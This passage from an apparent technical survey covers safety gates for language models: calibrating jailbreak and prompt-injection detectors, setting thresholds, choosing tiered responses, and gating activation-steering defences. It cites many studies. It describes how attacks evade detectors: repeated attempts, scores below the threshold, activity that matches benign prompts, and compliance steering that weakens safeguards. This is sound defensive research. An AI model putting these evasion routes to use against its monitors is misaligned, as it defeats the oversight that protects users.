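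Scores also need correcting when the share of attacks in the training data differs from the share in real traffic. The correction is simplest with odds, p/(1 − p):

odds in traffic = odds from the detector × (base odds in traffic / base odds in training).

If half of the training examples were attacks, the base odds in training were 1. If one real request in 10,000 is an attack, the base odds in traffic are 1/9,999. A score of 0.99 means odds of 99, which become 99/9,999 in traffic, or a probability of about 0.0098. A request that looks almost certain to be an attack therefore falls just below the blocking threshold of 0.0099. This calculation assumes that the attacks and benign requests in training resemble the real ones. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* makes a similar adjustment for trust, multiplying the odds by a factor between 0.25 and 20 depending on a document's source.

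Calibration errors can lead to worse decisions. *Act or Escalate?* (2026), which studies when an AI agent should act and when to hand a decision to a person, proves that expected cost rises with the size of any constant bias in the probabilities. In the blocking example, suppose a request has a 3% chance of being an attack but a score of 0.005. The gate lets it through at an expected cost of 30, although blocking it would have had an expected cost of 9.7.

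Detectors have often been badly calibrated. In *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested nine guard models, which are language models trained to classify text as safe or unsafe. The six that classify prompts had average ECEs of 14.4% to 28.5%, and several gave most of their verdicts with over 90% confidence. Even an accurate model could be poorly calibrated. On a set of jailbreak prompts, WildGuard had an F1 score of 92.8%, a measure that combines precision with the share of attacks caught, but an ECE of 34.9%. Temperature scaling reduced WildGuard's average ECE on ordinary benchmarks only from 14.4% to 14.0%, perhaps because the team chose T on one small dataset and applied it to all the others.

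### Why the far tail matters most

At a false alarm rate of 0.05%, a detector flags one in every 2,000 benign requests, the ones it scores highest. It can perform well on average and still do badly among such extreme scores.

*From Detection to Decision* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) compared several detectors of prompt injection on 47,611 examples. In prompt injection, text planted in a prompt or document redirects a model. One detector was Jev, a model from the company TypeSafe AI that returns a probability in answer to a question the developer writes. Another was GPT-5.5 with instructions to act as a judge. The judge had the higher AUROC, at 0.897 against 0.871 for Jev, but with thresholds that allowed a 1% false alarm rate, Jev caught 12.5% of attacks and the judge caught 8.4%. A developer who chose between the two by AUROC would have picked the one that caught fewer attacks at that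 false alarm rate. Both might do better on ordinary traffic, because the test included deliberately difficult benign prompts.

Small test sets cannot measure very low false alarm rates. If a detector raises no false alarms on n benign prompts, its actual false alarm rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. For the 250 safe prompts in XSTest, that upper limit is 1.2%. Showing that the rate is below 0.05% takes about 6,000 benign prompts with no false alarms, and the prompts must resemble those that real users send.

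Low-scoring attacks are even harder to study. A few missed attacks among a million requests barely change the ECE, even if the detector scored them all zero. Biswas (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, proves that m such misses among N requests can add at most m/N to the ECE. In the opening example, the five missed attacks would add at most 0.000005.

Biswas also measured the problem in three prompt-injection detectors. On harmful instructions hidden in documents, one had an ECE of 0.062 over all inputs, low enough to pass many audits, but an error of 0.907 on the attacks alone. The second figure is a severe test because it compares every attack's score with 1, and even a perfectly calibrated detector gives low scores to attacks that look like ordinary text. Biswas further reports that the detectors scored the attacks they missed as almost certainly harmless, with averages of 0.01 or less. Much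 of this follows from the thresholds, which were between 0.004 and 0.028, since a missed attack has to score below the threshold.

The most direct check is to label a large sample of low-scoring real requests and count the attacks. This takes a lot of work, because a reviewer would expect to find only ten attacks among 10,000 requests if each had a true attack probability of 0.001.

### Several tiers

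With more than one intervention available, the gate can choose the one with the lowest expected loss. Intervention k costs a_k when the request is benign and leaves harm r_k when it is an attack, so its expected loss is

L_k(p) = (1 − p)a_k + p × r_k.

Stronger interventions have a higher a and a lower r. The boundary between two neighbouring tiers is the value of p at which their losses are equal:

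p = (a_(k+1) − a_k) / ((a_(k+1) − a_k) + (r_k − r_(k+1))).

This is the earlier threshold with differences between tiers in place of totals. The numerator is the extra burden on a benign user from moving up a tier, and the second part of the denominator is the extra harm that the move prevents.

Suppose a system can respond to a request in three ways. Taking no action does no harm to a benign user but allows 1,000 units of harm if the request is an attack. Fallback, which hands the request to a less capable model, does 1 unit of harm to a benign user and allows 200 units from an attack. Blocking does 10 units of harm to a benign user and allows none from an attack. Fallback causes less expected harm than no action when the probability of an attack is above 1/(1 + 800), or about 0.00125. Blocking causes less expected harm than fallback when that probability is above 9/(9 + 200), or about 0.043.

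| Probability of attack | Loss from no action | Loss from fallback | Loss from blocking | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 10.0 | No action |
| 0.005 | 5.0 | 2.0 | 9.95 | Fallback |
| 0.02 | 20.0 | 5.0 | 9.8 | Fallback |
| 0.1 | 100.0 | 20.9 | 9.0 | Blocking |

*Expected losses for the hypothetical costs above.*

If blocking were the only intervention, it would start at a probability of 0.0099. With fallback added, requests between 0.00125 and 0.0099 get some protection instead of none, and requests between 0.0099 and 0.043 get a weaker model's answer instead of a refusal. At a probability of 0.02, fallback roughly halves the expected loss, from 9.8 to 5.0.

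A middle tier is not always worth having. Suppose fallback still leaves 200 units of harm but imposes a loss of 8.5 on benign users, because the weaker model's answers are poor. Fallback would then have a lower expected loss than no action only above an attack probability of about 0.0105, but blocking would have a lower expected loss than fallback from about 0.0074. Fallback is therefore never the best option, and the developer should drop it. In this example, fallback prevents 80% of the harm, so it is worth keeping only if benign users lose less than 80% of what they would lose from blocking.

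The same formula applies to an extra check. Suppose a check adds a loss of 0.05 from delay and computation, blocks whatever it flags, wrongly flags 1% of benign requests, and misses 5% of attacks. Its a is 0.05 + 0.01 × 10 = 0.15, and its r is 0.05 + 0.05 × 1,000 = 50.05. Both are lower than fallback's, so fallback should no longer have a tier of its own. The gate would send requests to the check when the probability of an attack is between about 0.00016 and 0.16, and block them outright above that.

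These gains depend on an accurate check. Lan and colleagues tested gates that could allow an input, block it, or defer it to the GPT-5.5 judge. The overall miss rate fell to 1% only when the gates deferred more than 91.8% of inputs, and the false alarm rate was then between 41% and 46%. Much of the problem was the judge's threshold, which the team had set to avoid misses even if that meant accepting almost any number of false alarms. On the data used to set the threshold, the judge flagged 98.6% of benign inputs. In the example above, a check with that false alarm rate would give benign users an average loss of about 9.9, almost as much as blocking.

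Different interventions can justify very different thresholds on the same score. *Deployment-Centered Evaluation* (2026) describes a model that predicts which queries to a clinical AI system will lead to a rejected response. The threshold chosen for withholding the response gave a precision of 0.88, with three false alarms in the test set. Lower thresholds for showing a warning flag identified 94–99% of the problem queries but produced many more false alarms, though a user who sees an unnecessary flag still gets the response.

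### What the model leaves out

The losses in these formulas are rough guesses, and the thresholds are sensitive to them. If the loss from a missed attack is 100 instead of 1,000, the threshold for blocking alone rises from 0.0099 to 0.091. If the loss is 10,000, the threshold falls to 0.001. A developer who is unsure of the loss can use its average, since expected loss depends only on the average. However, unlikely disasters may account for most of that average. If a miss has a 90% chance of causing a loss of 100 and a 10% chance of causing a loss of 9,100, the average is 1,000, and 910 of that comes from the less likely case.

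The model also treats each request separately, although attackers can try again. If the detector misses 5% of attempts and the attempts are independent, an attacker has a better than even chance of evading it within 14 tries and a 92% chance within 50. Real attempts are not independent, because attackers can learn from failure and some goals are harder to disguise than others. Still, a low miss rate per request can greatly overstate the protection against a persistent attacker.

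Repeated attempts also give the developer more evidence. In the opening example with a 1% false alarm rate, a flag multiplies the odds of an attack by 95, so one flag raises the probability from 0.01% to just under 1%. A second independent flag from the same user would raise it to about 47%, provided the user's requests are either all attacks or all benign. But a biologist or security researcher may trigger the detector repeatedly for the same innocent reason, so a second flag is often much weaker evidence.

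Finally, thresholds should differ by domain, because help with a biological weapon could cause far more harm than help with a petty scam. If we set the harm of missing a harmful request in a low-stakes domain at 20 and keep the harm of a wrongful block at 10, blocking makes sense only when the probability that the request is harmful is above 0.33. A detector with one general harm score cannot apply different thresholds by domain unless something else identifies the topic. The harm of a false alarm also varies, since losing an answer matters more to someone whose work depends on it.

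### Measured trade-offs

In *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026) measured the effect of moving a threshold. They placed Jev in front of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, and used 970 prompts, made up of 520 harmful instructions from AdvBench and the 200 unsafe and 250 safe prompts of XSTest. They recorded the responses and Jev scores once, then calculated how different gates would have handled them.

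The simplest gate blocked prompts with a score of at least 0.5. A tiered gate answered prompts below 0.3 directly and blocked those at 0.9 or above. For prompts in between, the model wrote a response, and Jev's score for that response determined whether the user saw it. Cognetti and Krishnamachari then looked for better thresholds for both gates.

| Gate | Harmful prompts answered | Safe prompts refused | Prompts needing a second check |
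|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.2% | 1.2% | – |
| Single threshold, 0.5 | 2.4% | 10.8% | – |
| Tiers at 0.3 and 0.9 | 5.6% | 4.0% | 8.1% |
| Single threshold, 0.765 | 4.6% | 4.0% | – |
| Tiers at 0.6 and 0.8 | 3.9% | 4.0% | 3.0% |

*Figures from Cognetti and Krishnamachari. The last gate also used a slightly stricter threshold, 0.45, for responses.*

Compared with a single threshold of 0.5, the original tiers wrongly refused fewer prompts but answered more harmful ones. Raising the single threshold to 0.765 gave the same refusal rate as the original tiers and let fewer harmful prompts through than they did, without a second check. Retuned tiers did slightly better still, answering 3.9% of harmful prompts against 4.6% for the raised threshold.

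That advantage may not be real, because the team chose and tested these thresholds on the same prompts. When they tuned both gates on 60% of the prompts and tested them on the rest, each gate answered 2.8% of harmful prompts and refused 14% of safe ones. The tiered gate that did best on the tuning data had no middle tier. Both gates exceeded the 10% refusal limit used in tuning, but with only about 100 safe prompts in the test, the four-point excess could easily be due to chance.

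The second check was the weak part of the original tiered gate. It stopped 7 of the 36 responses to harmful prompts that it reviewed (19%) and 6 of the 43 responses to safe prompts (14%), so it barely distinguished between them. One reason may be that Jev saw the response without the user's question. The check allowed an answer to "What is suicide?", which the single threshold at 0.5 had blocked, but it stopped an answer about staging a massacre for a television show. Some of the responses to harmful prompts that it passed may have been harmless. In a manual review of 40 of the unguarded model's answers to harmful prompts, 6 were judged safe.

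The best threshold also depended on the prompts. AdvBench prompts had an average score of 0.98, so the gate blocked nearly all of them across a wide range of thresholds. Unsafe XSTest prompts averaged 0.87, and many more got through as the threshold rose. At a threshold of 0.765, the model answered 14.5% of these unsafe prompts. None of the test sets contained disguised requests, so the results may greatly overstate the gate's protection against jailbreaks.

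We also can't infer from these thresholds how bad a false alarm is relative to a miss. A threshold of 0.765, read as a true probability, would be right only if a false alarm were more than three times as bad as a miss. But almost three quarters of the test prompts were harmful, so in real traffic a score of 0.765 would correspond to a far lower probability that the prompt is harmful.

*Retrieval-Augmented Defense* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), presented at the ACL computational linguistics conference, describes a system that also lets developers adjust the balance between safety and usefulness. The system keeps a database of known attacks and uses relevant examples to infer what a new prompt is really asking for and how it tries to get around the safeguards. Developers can add new kinds of attack to the database without retraining. The team tested the defence at a range of settings and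 reports that it greatly weakened strong jailbreaks while rejecting few benign requests. Results for a range of settings are more useful than results for one, because developers who weigh false alarms and missed attacks differently can each choose the setting that suits them.

One threshold may still not suit every kind of attack. *Reflex-Guard* (Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues, 2026) describes a small local classifier that estimates the probability that a prompt is harmful. The default threshold was 0.25, and the best version caught 95.9% of harmful prompts in the main test and every example from two further families of attack. It caught none of the 60 examples from a third family at 0.25, but all 60 at 0.03.

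Ahmed and colleagues report that lowering the threshold to 0.03 caused no false alarms, because none of the 2,000 benign test prompts scored above 0.027. This conflicts with the 95.2% precision they report at a threshold of 0.25, which implies that about 120 of those benign prompts scored at least 0.25. They also state that most of the third family of attacks scored between 0.019 and 0.023, too low for a threshold of 0.03 to catch. The study gives good reason to test each kind of attack separately, but it does not show that the threshold can be lowered without causing false alarms.

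As a compromise, they suggest applying the lower threshold only to prompts whose structure resembles the third family. That would limit the false alarms but concentrate them on honest users who phrase their requests similarly.

The reported precision also depends on the test set, in which more than half of the prompts were harmful. The detector raised about 120 false alarms on 2,000 benign prompts, a rate of roughly 6%. If only one request in 10,000 were an attack, the same detector would flag about 62,000 benign requests and catch 96 attacks in every million requests, and its precision would fall from 95.2% to about 0.15%.

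## Steering the model's internal activity only when an attack is detected

Once a request's score passes a threshold, the gate can change how the model processes the request instead of blocking it. One way to do this is steering, which adds a chosen direction to the model's internal activity while it runs:

h′ = h + λv.

Here h is the list of numbers that represents a token at one layer, v is a list of the same length called the steering vector, and λ sets the strength. If h is (2, 1), v is (−1, 3) and λ is 0.5, then h′ is (1.5, 2.5). In a real model the lists contain thousands of numbers, but steering needs only one multiplication and one addition for each, a tiny fraction of the model's computation. Steering doesn't change the model's weights, so setting λ to 0 restores the original model.

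### Where the steering vector comes from

To find a vector for refusal, developers compare the model's activity on two contrasting sets of examples. The simplest method subtracts one average from the other:

v = (average h when the model refuses) − (average h when it complies).

In *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024) computed a vector v from pairs of examples that differed in little except whether the answer began by refusing or complying. They followed each of 100 harmless instructions with typical openings of both kinds, such as "Sorry I can't" and "Sure! Let me", which gave 10,000 pairs. The vector v is the main direction in which the model's internal activity differed between the two sides of these pairs. Adding v to that activity pushes the model towards refusing, and subtracting it pushes the model towards complying.

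Each layer has its own v, and developers usually choose which layers to steer by trial. In *SafeSteer*, Zeng, Liang and colleagues (2025) steered vision-language models, which take images as well as text. In one model, steering near layer 15, in the middle of the network, gave the fewest successful attacks and the best ordinary answers. They suggest that steering earlier layers disrupts the model's understanding of the input, while steering later layers comes too late to reverse a decision to answer. In *NeuroArmor*, Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) instead steered the last layer of Llama-3-8B because this stopped the most attacks, although steering earlier layers blocked far fewer benign prompts.

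Where in a layer developers measure v also matters. Each layer adds its output to a running total that passes through the whole network. Bosco and Srinivasan (2026), in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, found that a direction measured in a layer's output controlled refusal, while one measured in the running total produced degenerate text. Once they had a good direction, adding it in either place made little difference to the result.

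### The cost of steering every prompt

Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaSteer*, tested using the same λ for every prompt. They disguised 100 harmful questions using seven kinds of jailbreak and sent them to three open models. Without a defence, about half of the attacks succeeded against Llama-3.1-8B and 79% against Qwen2.5-7B. With a constant push towards refusal, none succeeded against either model.

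The damage to benign answers differed between the models. Llama answered only 4% of XSTest's safe questions, down from 92.4%, so its main problem was over-refusal. Qwen still answered 71.6% of them, but its score on school mathematics problems fell from 96% to 1%. Constant steering can therefore ruin fluency even in a model that still answers most safe questions.

A push strong enough to overcome a well-disguised attack will also overcome an ordinary request, because the equation adds the same λv to both. Researchers usually look for a compromise. *PatchBench* (2026), for example, chose the λ that produced the most refusals without distorting the meaning of answers too much, and Bosco and Srinivasan kept the strength below the point at which the text degenerated. A weaker push does less damage but may not stop well-disguised attacks.

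### An on/off gate

Conditional activation steering (CAST), which Lee and colleagues introduced in 2024, avoids this compromise by steering only some prompts:

h′ = h + f × λ × v,

where f is 1 if the prompt meets a condition and 0 if it does not. The condition uses a second vector, c, which represents a category of prompt. To obtain a c for harmful requests, the team generated 4,050 harmful prompts in 45 categories, paired each with a harmless instruction, and again extracted the main direction of difference. While the model runs, CAST measures how closely h lines up with c at one layer and compares the result with a threshold. In Hermes 2 Pro, a model with 8 billion parameters, CAST made this check at layer 7 and steered the model if the value was below 0.048. A search over layers and thresholds picked the settings with the highest F1 score, which takes no account of how much worse a missed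 attack is than a false alarm.

In a test on 450 harmful prompts and 500 harmless ones, CAST raised Hermes 2 Pro's refusal rate from 19.3% to 83.3% on the harmful prompts, but only from 1.0% to 2.4% on the harmless ones. For an early Qwen model, the rate rose from 45.8% to 90.7% on harmful prompts and from 0% to 2.2% on harmless ones. The harmful prompts were undisguised requests, so the test did not measure protection against jailbreaks.

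CAST can also combine conditions, as in "refuse if the request involves hate speech or adult content". Each condition has its own vector and threshold, so a developer could set a lower threshold for more dangerous topics.

Later jailbreak tests of CAST produced very different results. On Gemma-2-9B, 27% of attacks succeeded in the test by Sheng and colleagues, compared with 66% in a similar test in *AdaSteer* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2025). Both teams also used AlpacaEval, in which a judge compares the defended model's answers to ordinary instructions with the undefended model's, so a win rate of 50% means no change. CAST's win rate was 24.7% in the first test and 50.3% in the second. The simplest explanation is that the gate switched on far more often in the first test, which would both stop more attacks and damage more answers.

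Sheng and colleagues also found that all three of their models scored zero on two sets of mathematics problems under CAST. They think the gate misclassified the problems as malicious prompts. This may have happened because the problems were unlike the everyday instructions used as harmless examples.

### A strength that depends on the input

Instead of switching a fixed push on or off, AdaSteer calculates how strong a push each prompt needs. It uses two directions:

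h′ = h + λ_r v_r + λ_c v_c.

The first direction, v_r, pushes towards refusal. To find it, Zhao and colleagues compared harmful prompts that the model refused with harmful prompts that it answered. They then steered the answered prompts with increasing strength until the model refused, and found that prompts lying further from refusal along this direction needed a stronger push. A straight line fits the pattern well enough to predict the strength:

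λ_r = w × (position along the direction) + b,

where w and b come from the fitted examples.

This rule is not enough by itself, because some benign prompts also lie far from refusal. The method therefore uses a second direction, found by comparing the benign and harmful prompts that the model answered. The more benign a prompt looks along this direction, the larger λ_c becomes and the more strongly v_c pushes the model back towards answering. In Llama-3.1-8B, the safe XSTest prompts and one kind of jailbreak received the same average push towards refusal, 0.08, but the average push towards answering was 0.32 for the XSTest prompts and only 0.01 for the jailbreaks.

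With the second push removed, Llama was almost as well protected, but it answered 74.4% of safe prompts, down from 97.8%. The safe prompts came from XSTest and OKTest, another set of harmless questions with alarming wording. Removing the first push instead left Llama barely better protected than it was with no defence.

AdaSteer steers the model without waiting for a threshold to be crossed. Even ordinary AlpacaEval instructions received an average λ_r of 0.09 and λ_c of 0.22. The earlier estimate of the average benign loss, f × D, assumes that unflagged requests lose nothing, so it does not apply here. The loss depends on how well the two pushes cancel out, and AlpacaEval win rates of 48% to 50% suggest that they mostly do.

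In *Steering Away from Harm*, Wang, Wang and Zhang (2024) subtracted a harmful direction from the internal activity of vision-language models, in proportion to how far the activity already pointed that way. Activity with no harmful component stayed unchanged. On images that attackers had altered to cause a jailbreak, this method cut the attack success rate against Qwen2-VL from 67–76% to 5–18%.

SafeSteer, the defence by Zeng and colleagues, builds a new steering vector for every input. It runs the input with and without a safety instruction and takes the difference in activity. It then strengthens the part of the difference that lies along five directions typical of safety instructions, and weakens the rest. A classifier that reads the model's internal activity gives the input a risk score p between 0 and 1, and the strength is

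λ = λ_max × (2p − 1).

When λ_max is 1, a score of 0.9 gives a push of 0.8 towards safety, and a score of 0.5 gives no push. A score of 0.1 gives a push of 0.8 in the opposite direction, which is meant to make benign answers more informative. SafeSteer steers only the first tokens of the answer (30 in LLaVA-v1.5), and it puts the safety instruction before the answer only if the score is above 0.5.

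Zeng and colleagues added the parts of the defence to LLaVA-v1.5 one at a time to find out what each contributed. They used 40 harmful requests in eight forms, and measured ordinary performance with MM-Vet, a test of questions about images.

| Defence | Attack success | MM-Vet score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.8% | 28.1 |
| Safety instruction on every input | 21.2% | 9.2 |
| Safety instruction only on flagged inputs | 21.2% | 27.8 |
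| Plus steering with the unrefined vector | 13.4% | 28.0 |
| Plus the refined vector | 10.9% | 29.7 |
| Plus a strength that varies with the score | 5.9% | 29.8 |

*Figures from Zeng and colleagues.*

Comparing the second and third rows shows the value of a gate unusually clearly. Applying the instruction selectively recovered nearly all of the lost performance without letting more attacks through. However, the benign questions were easy to tell apart from attacks (the classifier's AUROC was 0.997), and the gate would probably perform worse on harmless images and questions that look dangerous. SafeSteer also needs an extra pass through the model, and it increased the average response time on MM-Vet by about a fifth.

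A more serious weakness is that the formula for λ reverses direction at p = 0.5, even though a missed attack is usually much worse than a false alarm. If p is a true probability, a request with a 30% chance of being an attack is pushed away from safety with a strength of 0.4, whereas under the hypothetical penalties for errors used earlier, any request with more than about a 1% chance should be blocked.

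### A projection that spares benign inputs

AlphaSteer replaces the fixed steering vector with a matrix, Δ, that calculates a different vector for each input:

h′ = h + λΔh.

Sheng and colleagues designed Δ so that Δh is close to zero for benign prompts and close to the refusal vector for malicious ones.

The first is to find directions in which benign prompts produce little activity. Suppose activity consists of three numbers and the third is always zero for benign prompts, as in (2, 1, 0) and (−1, 3, 0). A projection P that sets the first two numbers to zero and keeps the third will turn every benign prompt into (0, 0, 0) and a malicious prompt at (1, 2, 4) into (0, 0, 4). In a real model, benign prompts produce some activity in almost every direction, so the team keeps the directions where they produce the least.

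In the second step, a regression finds the matrix that best turns what is left of the malicious prompts into the refusal vector r. Δ is the product of this matrix and P. In the example, (0, 0, 4) produces r, and the benign prompts still produce zero. A prompt with 0.4 as its third number would get a tenth of r, so the strength varies with the input without a set threshold.

AlphaSteer preserved ordinary ability much better than constant steering did. With AlphaSteer, Llama-3.1-8B's scores on the two sets of mathematics problems rose from 45% to 46% and from 81% to 84%. The share of safe XSTest questions the model answered fell from 92.4% to 91.2%.

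AlphaSteer did less well in an outside comparison. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) compared it with a method that decides separately for each token how strongly to steer. That method gave better trade-offs on all three models tested, and AlphaSteer's accuracy on a general-knowledge test fell most on Qwen2.5-7B. The projection protects inputs that resemble the benign examples used to build it, but other benign inputs may still have activity in the directions it keeps. AlphaSteer also gives no protection against an attack whose activity stays within the range of benign prompts, such as an attack whose third number is zero in the three-number example.

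### Refusing or recovering

All of these methods steer the model towards refusing suspicious prompts, but many of those prompts are harmless questions about sensitive subjects. NeuroArmor, published in June 2026, can instead steer the model towards answering such questions helpfully.

NeuroArmor first summarises the prompt's topic and writes three safe variants, for example an analysis of the risks, an explanation of why a request might be refused, and a request for a lawful alternative. The model processes these variants out of the user's sight. NeuroArmor then compares the model's activity on the original prompt with its activity on the variants, and a detector flags the prompt if the differences are unusual. Prompts that are not flagged go through unchanged.

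A flagged prompt goes to one of two branches. The refusal branch moves the model's activity towards the safe direction until the answer becomes a refusal. The recovery branch uses the safe variants to guide the model towards a useful and harmless reading of the question.

Lin and colleagues tested NeuroArmor on 2,416 jailbreak prompts and 2,925 benign ones from XSTest and OR-Bench-Hard. On Llama-3-8B, the share of jailbreaks that went unblocked fell from 41.6% to 1.6%. Not every unblocked answer was harmful, but the share of answers that GPT-4 judged harmful also fell, from 25.7% to 0.9%. The system also reduced the share of benign prompts blocked from 30.3% to 22.1%. Attacks spread over several turns were harder to stop, and 13.8% still got through.

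Almost all of the improvement on benign prompts came from OR-Bench-Hard, where the share blocked fell from 65.4% to 47.8%. The way NeuroArmor writes its variants may be one cause of the remaining blocks. If it has no stored variants for a prompt, it looks for words such as "hack" and "bomb" to decide which kind to write, and words like these also cause many false alarms in text classifiers.

When the team removed the gate and applied the intervention to every prompt, all attacks failed, but so did all 2,925 benign prompts. The detector alone left 39.4% of attacks unblocked. The good results therefore depend on combining the detector with the intervention.

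### Rescaling the model's own updates

TERM, published in November 2026, uses no steering vector at all. Dang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TERM*, start from attention, the mechanism by which a model decides how much each earlier token should influence the current one. They measure how widely the model spreads its attention over n earlier tokens with a normalised entropy:

H = −(1 / log n) × Σ p_i log p_i,

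where p_i is the share of attention that token i receives. H is 0 if one token receives all the attention and 1 if every token receives the same amount.

Some prompts naturally produce wider attention than others, so TERM first measures H near the end of the prompt and uses the result as a baseline. As the model writes its answer, TERM tracks how far H rises above this baseline, adjusts for the usual size of such changes, and converts the result to a number η between 0 and 1. It then adds up the evidence over time:

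C(now) = ρ × C(before) + (1 − ρ) × η.

Suppose ρ and η are both 0.9. C is 0.09 after one such token and about 0.79 after 20 in a row, so a lasting rise in entropy has a much larger effect than a brief one.

A layer normally adds an update R to its input, giving h + R. TERM changes this to h + ωR, where ω = 1 − βC, with a minimum of −1. As an illustration, if β is 2, a C of 0.09 gives an ω of 0.82, so the layer keeps most of its usual effect, while a C of 0.79 gives an ω of −0.58, which reverses the update. Dang and colleagues stress that C does not measure harm, since benign answers can also cause lasting rises. They found that the same operation tended to move harmful prompts towards refusal and benign XSTest prompts away from it, but the equations do not explain this difference.

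| Defence | Model | Attack success | Safe prompts refused | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdaSteer | Llama-3.1-8B | 61.9% → 8.1% | 5.6% → 2.1% | 50.0% |
| AdaSteer | Qwen2.5-7B | 58.6% → 8.3% | 5.0% → 8.9% | 48.4% |
| AdaSteer | Gemma-2-9B | 69.7% → 14.1% | 13.7% → 7.2% | 48.3% |
| AlphaSteer | Llama-3.1-8B | 52.0% → 8.1% | 7.6% → 8.8% | 48.1% |
| AlphaSteer | Qwen2.5-7B | 79.4% → 2.7% | 2.8% → 4.4% | 48.1% |
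| AlphaSteer | Gemma-2-9B | 75.3% → 1.8% | 18.0% → 20.8% | 48.5% |
| TERM | Llama-3.1-8B | 61.9% → 3.0% | 5.6% → 1.4% | 50.5% |
| TERM | Qwen2.5-7B | 58.6% → 1.6% | 5.0% → 0.6% | 51.9% |
| TERM | Gemma-2-9B | 69.7% → 10.7% | 13.7% → 6.8% | 48.8% |

*Arrows run from the undefended to the defended model. Each team tested its own defence. AlphaSteer's safe prompts come from XSTest alone, the others' from XSTest and OKTest.*

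TERM did better than AdaSteer on all three models against the same seven kinds of attack. AlphaSteer's figures are not directly comparable, because one kind of attack was different and attacks succeeded at different rates on the undefended models.

TERM's advantage shrank or disappeared on other models. On Qwen3-8B, it reduced attack success only from 33.3% to 31.6%. On Gemma3-4B, it reduced attack success from 57.3% to 36.7% but raised wrongful refusals from 8.7% to 11.7%. On Qwen3-14B, wrongful refusals rose from 2.9% to 7.4%. Model size does not explain the pattern, since one of the largest gains was on a model with 1.7 billion parameters. A developer would have to test TERM on each new model before relying on it.

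### Deciding once per prompt

TERM adjusts its intervention at every token, while Bosco and Srinivasan's gate, described in September 2026, turns steering on or off once per prompt. An activation probe scores the prompt, and if the score is above the threshold, the gate steers the whole answer. Otherwise the model runs normally.

They chose this design because the tokens a model writes after a flagged prompt also score as harmful. A gate that scored each new token would therefore keep triggering itself and push answers further towards refusal. Results from TERM suggest that this can happen. When Dang and colleagues removed the accumulation step, so that TERM reacted to each token separately, wrongful refusals rose from 1.4% to 83.4%. Deciding once also saves computation, which is why *C-ΔΘ* (2026) ran CAST's check only while the model was reading the prompt.

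The drawback is that if an attack scores below the gate's threshold, the model stays unsteered even when the answer becomes plainly harmful.

*Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (Mitra, June 2026) argues that this problem affects a wide class of defences. If a defence decides whether to intervene by comparing activity at one layer with a benign reference, it will not respond to an attack whose activity keeps matching that reference, even if it checks every token. The argument is sound but nearly true by definition, and the practical question is how often real attacks achieve such a match.

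Mitra compared five approaches: no defence, constant steering, CAST, AlphaSteer and steering triggered by a probe. The tests covered seven models with 7 to 31 billion parameters and five kinds of attack. Mitra originally reported that every approach had a weakness and that one kind of attack often succeeded against all of them. In November 2026, however, Mitra added a note saying that errors in the evaluation code left the experimental results unsupported, so only the theoretical argument still stands.

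Even without the errors, the test sets were too small for fine comparisons. They had 50 benign prompts and 40 prompts for each kind of attack, except one kind that had 20.

### When the gate is wrong

A wrong decision by the gate can undo the benefit of selective steering, as CAST's zero scores in mathematics show. A false alarm can also be harder to notice when it triggers steering instead of a block, because users may not realise that an answer has become vague or inaccurate, whereas a refusal is obvious.

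Pushing a model towards compliance to reduce over-refusal can also make it easier to jailbreak. In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) applied such a push to every prompt on three older open models. The refusal rate on 100 harmless instructions fell from 18% to 1% on Gemma-7B, from 9% to 6% on Llama-2-7B, and from 2% to 0% on Llama-3-8B. But jailbreaks succeeded more often on all three models, in some cases nearly 99% of the time.

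They trace the effect mainly to the first few words of the answer. Safety training makes a model likely to begin its reply to a harmful request with a refusal, and the rest of the reply tends to follow from that beginning. Steering towards compliance makes such openings less likely and moves the model's internal representation of a harmful request closer to that of a harmless one. Even steering that only encouraged the model to write in JSON, a structured data format, weakened its safeguards.

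AdaSteer and SafeSteer steer the model towards compliance only when an input looks benign, so the risk is smaller than in that experiment. But they also do this when a jailbreak looks benign. If this raised the success rate of missed attacks from 50% to 80% in the hypothetical system described earlier, the overall attack success rate would rise from 9.5% to 12.5%.

A simpler alternative to steering a flagged prompt towards refusal is to return a fixed refusal. Bosco and Srinivasan compared the two using the same detector. On Falcon-Mamba-7B, which does not use attention, their steering gate reduced the success of one kind of attack from 98% to 5%, but it did no better than the fixed refusal, which needs no steering vector, choice of layer or tuning of λ. Steering is therefore more useful where it can do what a fixed refusal cannot, such as guiding a borderline question to a harmless answer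 or applying a weak push when the evidence is weak. NeuroArmor's recovery branch is the clearest example, although it still left nearly half of the hardest benign prompts unanswered.

Attackers who know about a steering defence can defeat it at least sometimes. Lin and colleagues report this for NeuroArmor, and Bosco and Srinivasan report it for their gate on a transformer.

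## Graded responses around the model: extra checks, weaker models, blocks and account limits

Steering changes how the model processes a flagged request. A developer can also respond without intervening inside the model, by delaying the answer, sending the request to a different model or limiting the user's account. The table lists the main options, roughly from mildest to strongest.

| Response | What a wrongly flagged user loses | What an attacker is denied |
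|---|---|---|
| Normal answer | Nothing | Nothing |
| Logging for review | Some privacy | Secrecy, if someone reads the log |
| Extra check | Time | Any answer the check catches |
| Added safety instruction | Some detail or directness | Help, if the model follows the instruction |
| Bounded answer | Practical detail | Usable instructions |
| Weaker model | Quality on difficult tasks | Abilities that only the stronger model has |
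| Block | The whole answer | The whole answer |
| Account limit | Access for later requests too | Further attempts from that account |

Logging does not stop an attack in progress, but it can reveal a series of attempts that each looked harmless. An extra check places little burden on honest users only if it is accurate. A safety instruction is easy to add, but the model may ignore it. Zeng and colleagues' results showed that such an instruction damages ordinary answers far less when a gate decides whether to apply it.

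A bounded answer gives general information but omits the details that would make it dangerous. OpenAI trained GPT-5 to answer this way and calls the method safe-completions. A simple choice between answering and refusing works badly for dual-use subjects, because a biology question can be safe to answer in outline but dangerous to answer in full. Safe-completions training focuses on the safety of the answer rather than the user's intent, so legitimate researchers who need the dangerous details don't get them either. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5 was safer than an earlier model trained to refuse, especially on dual-use prompts.

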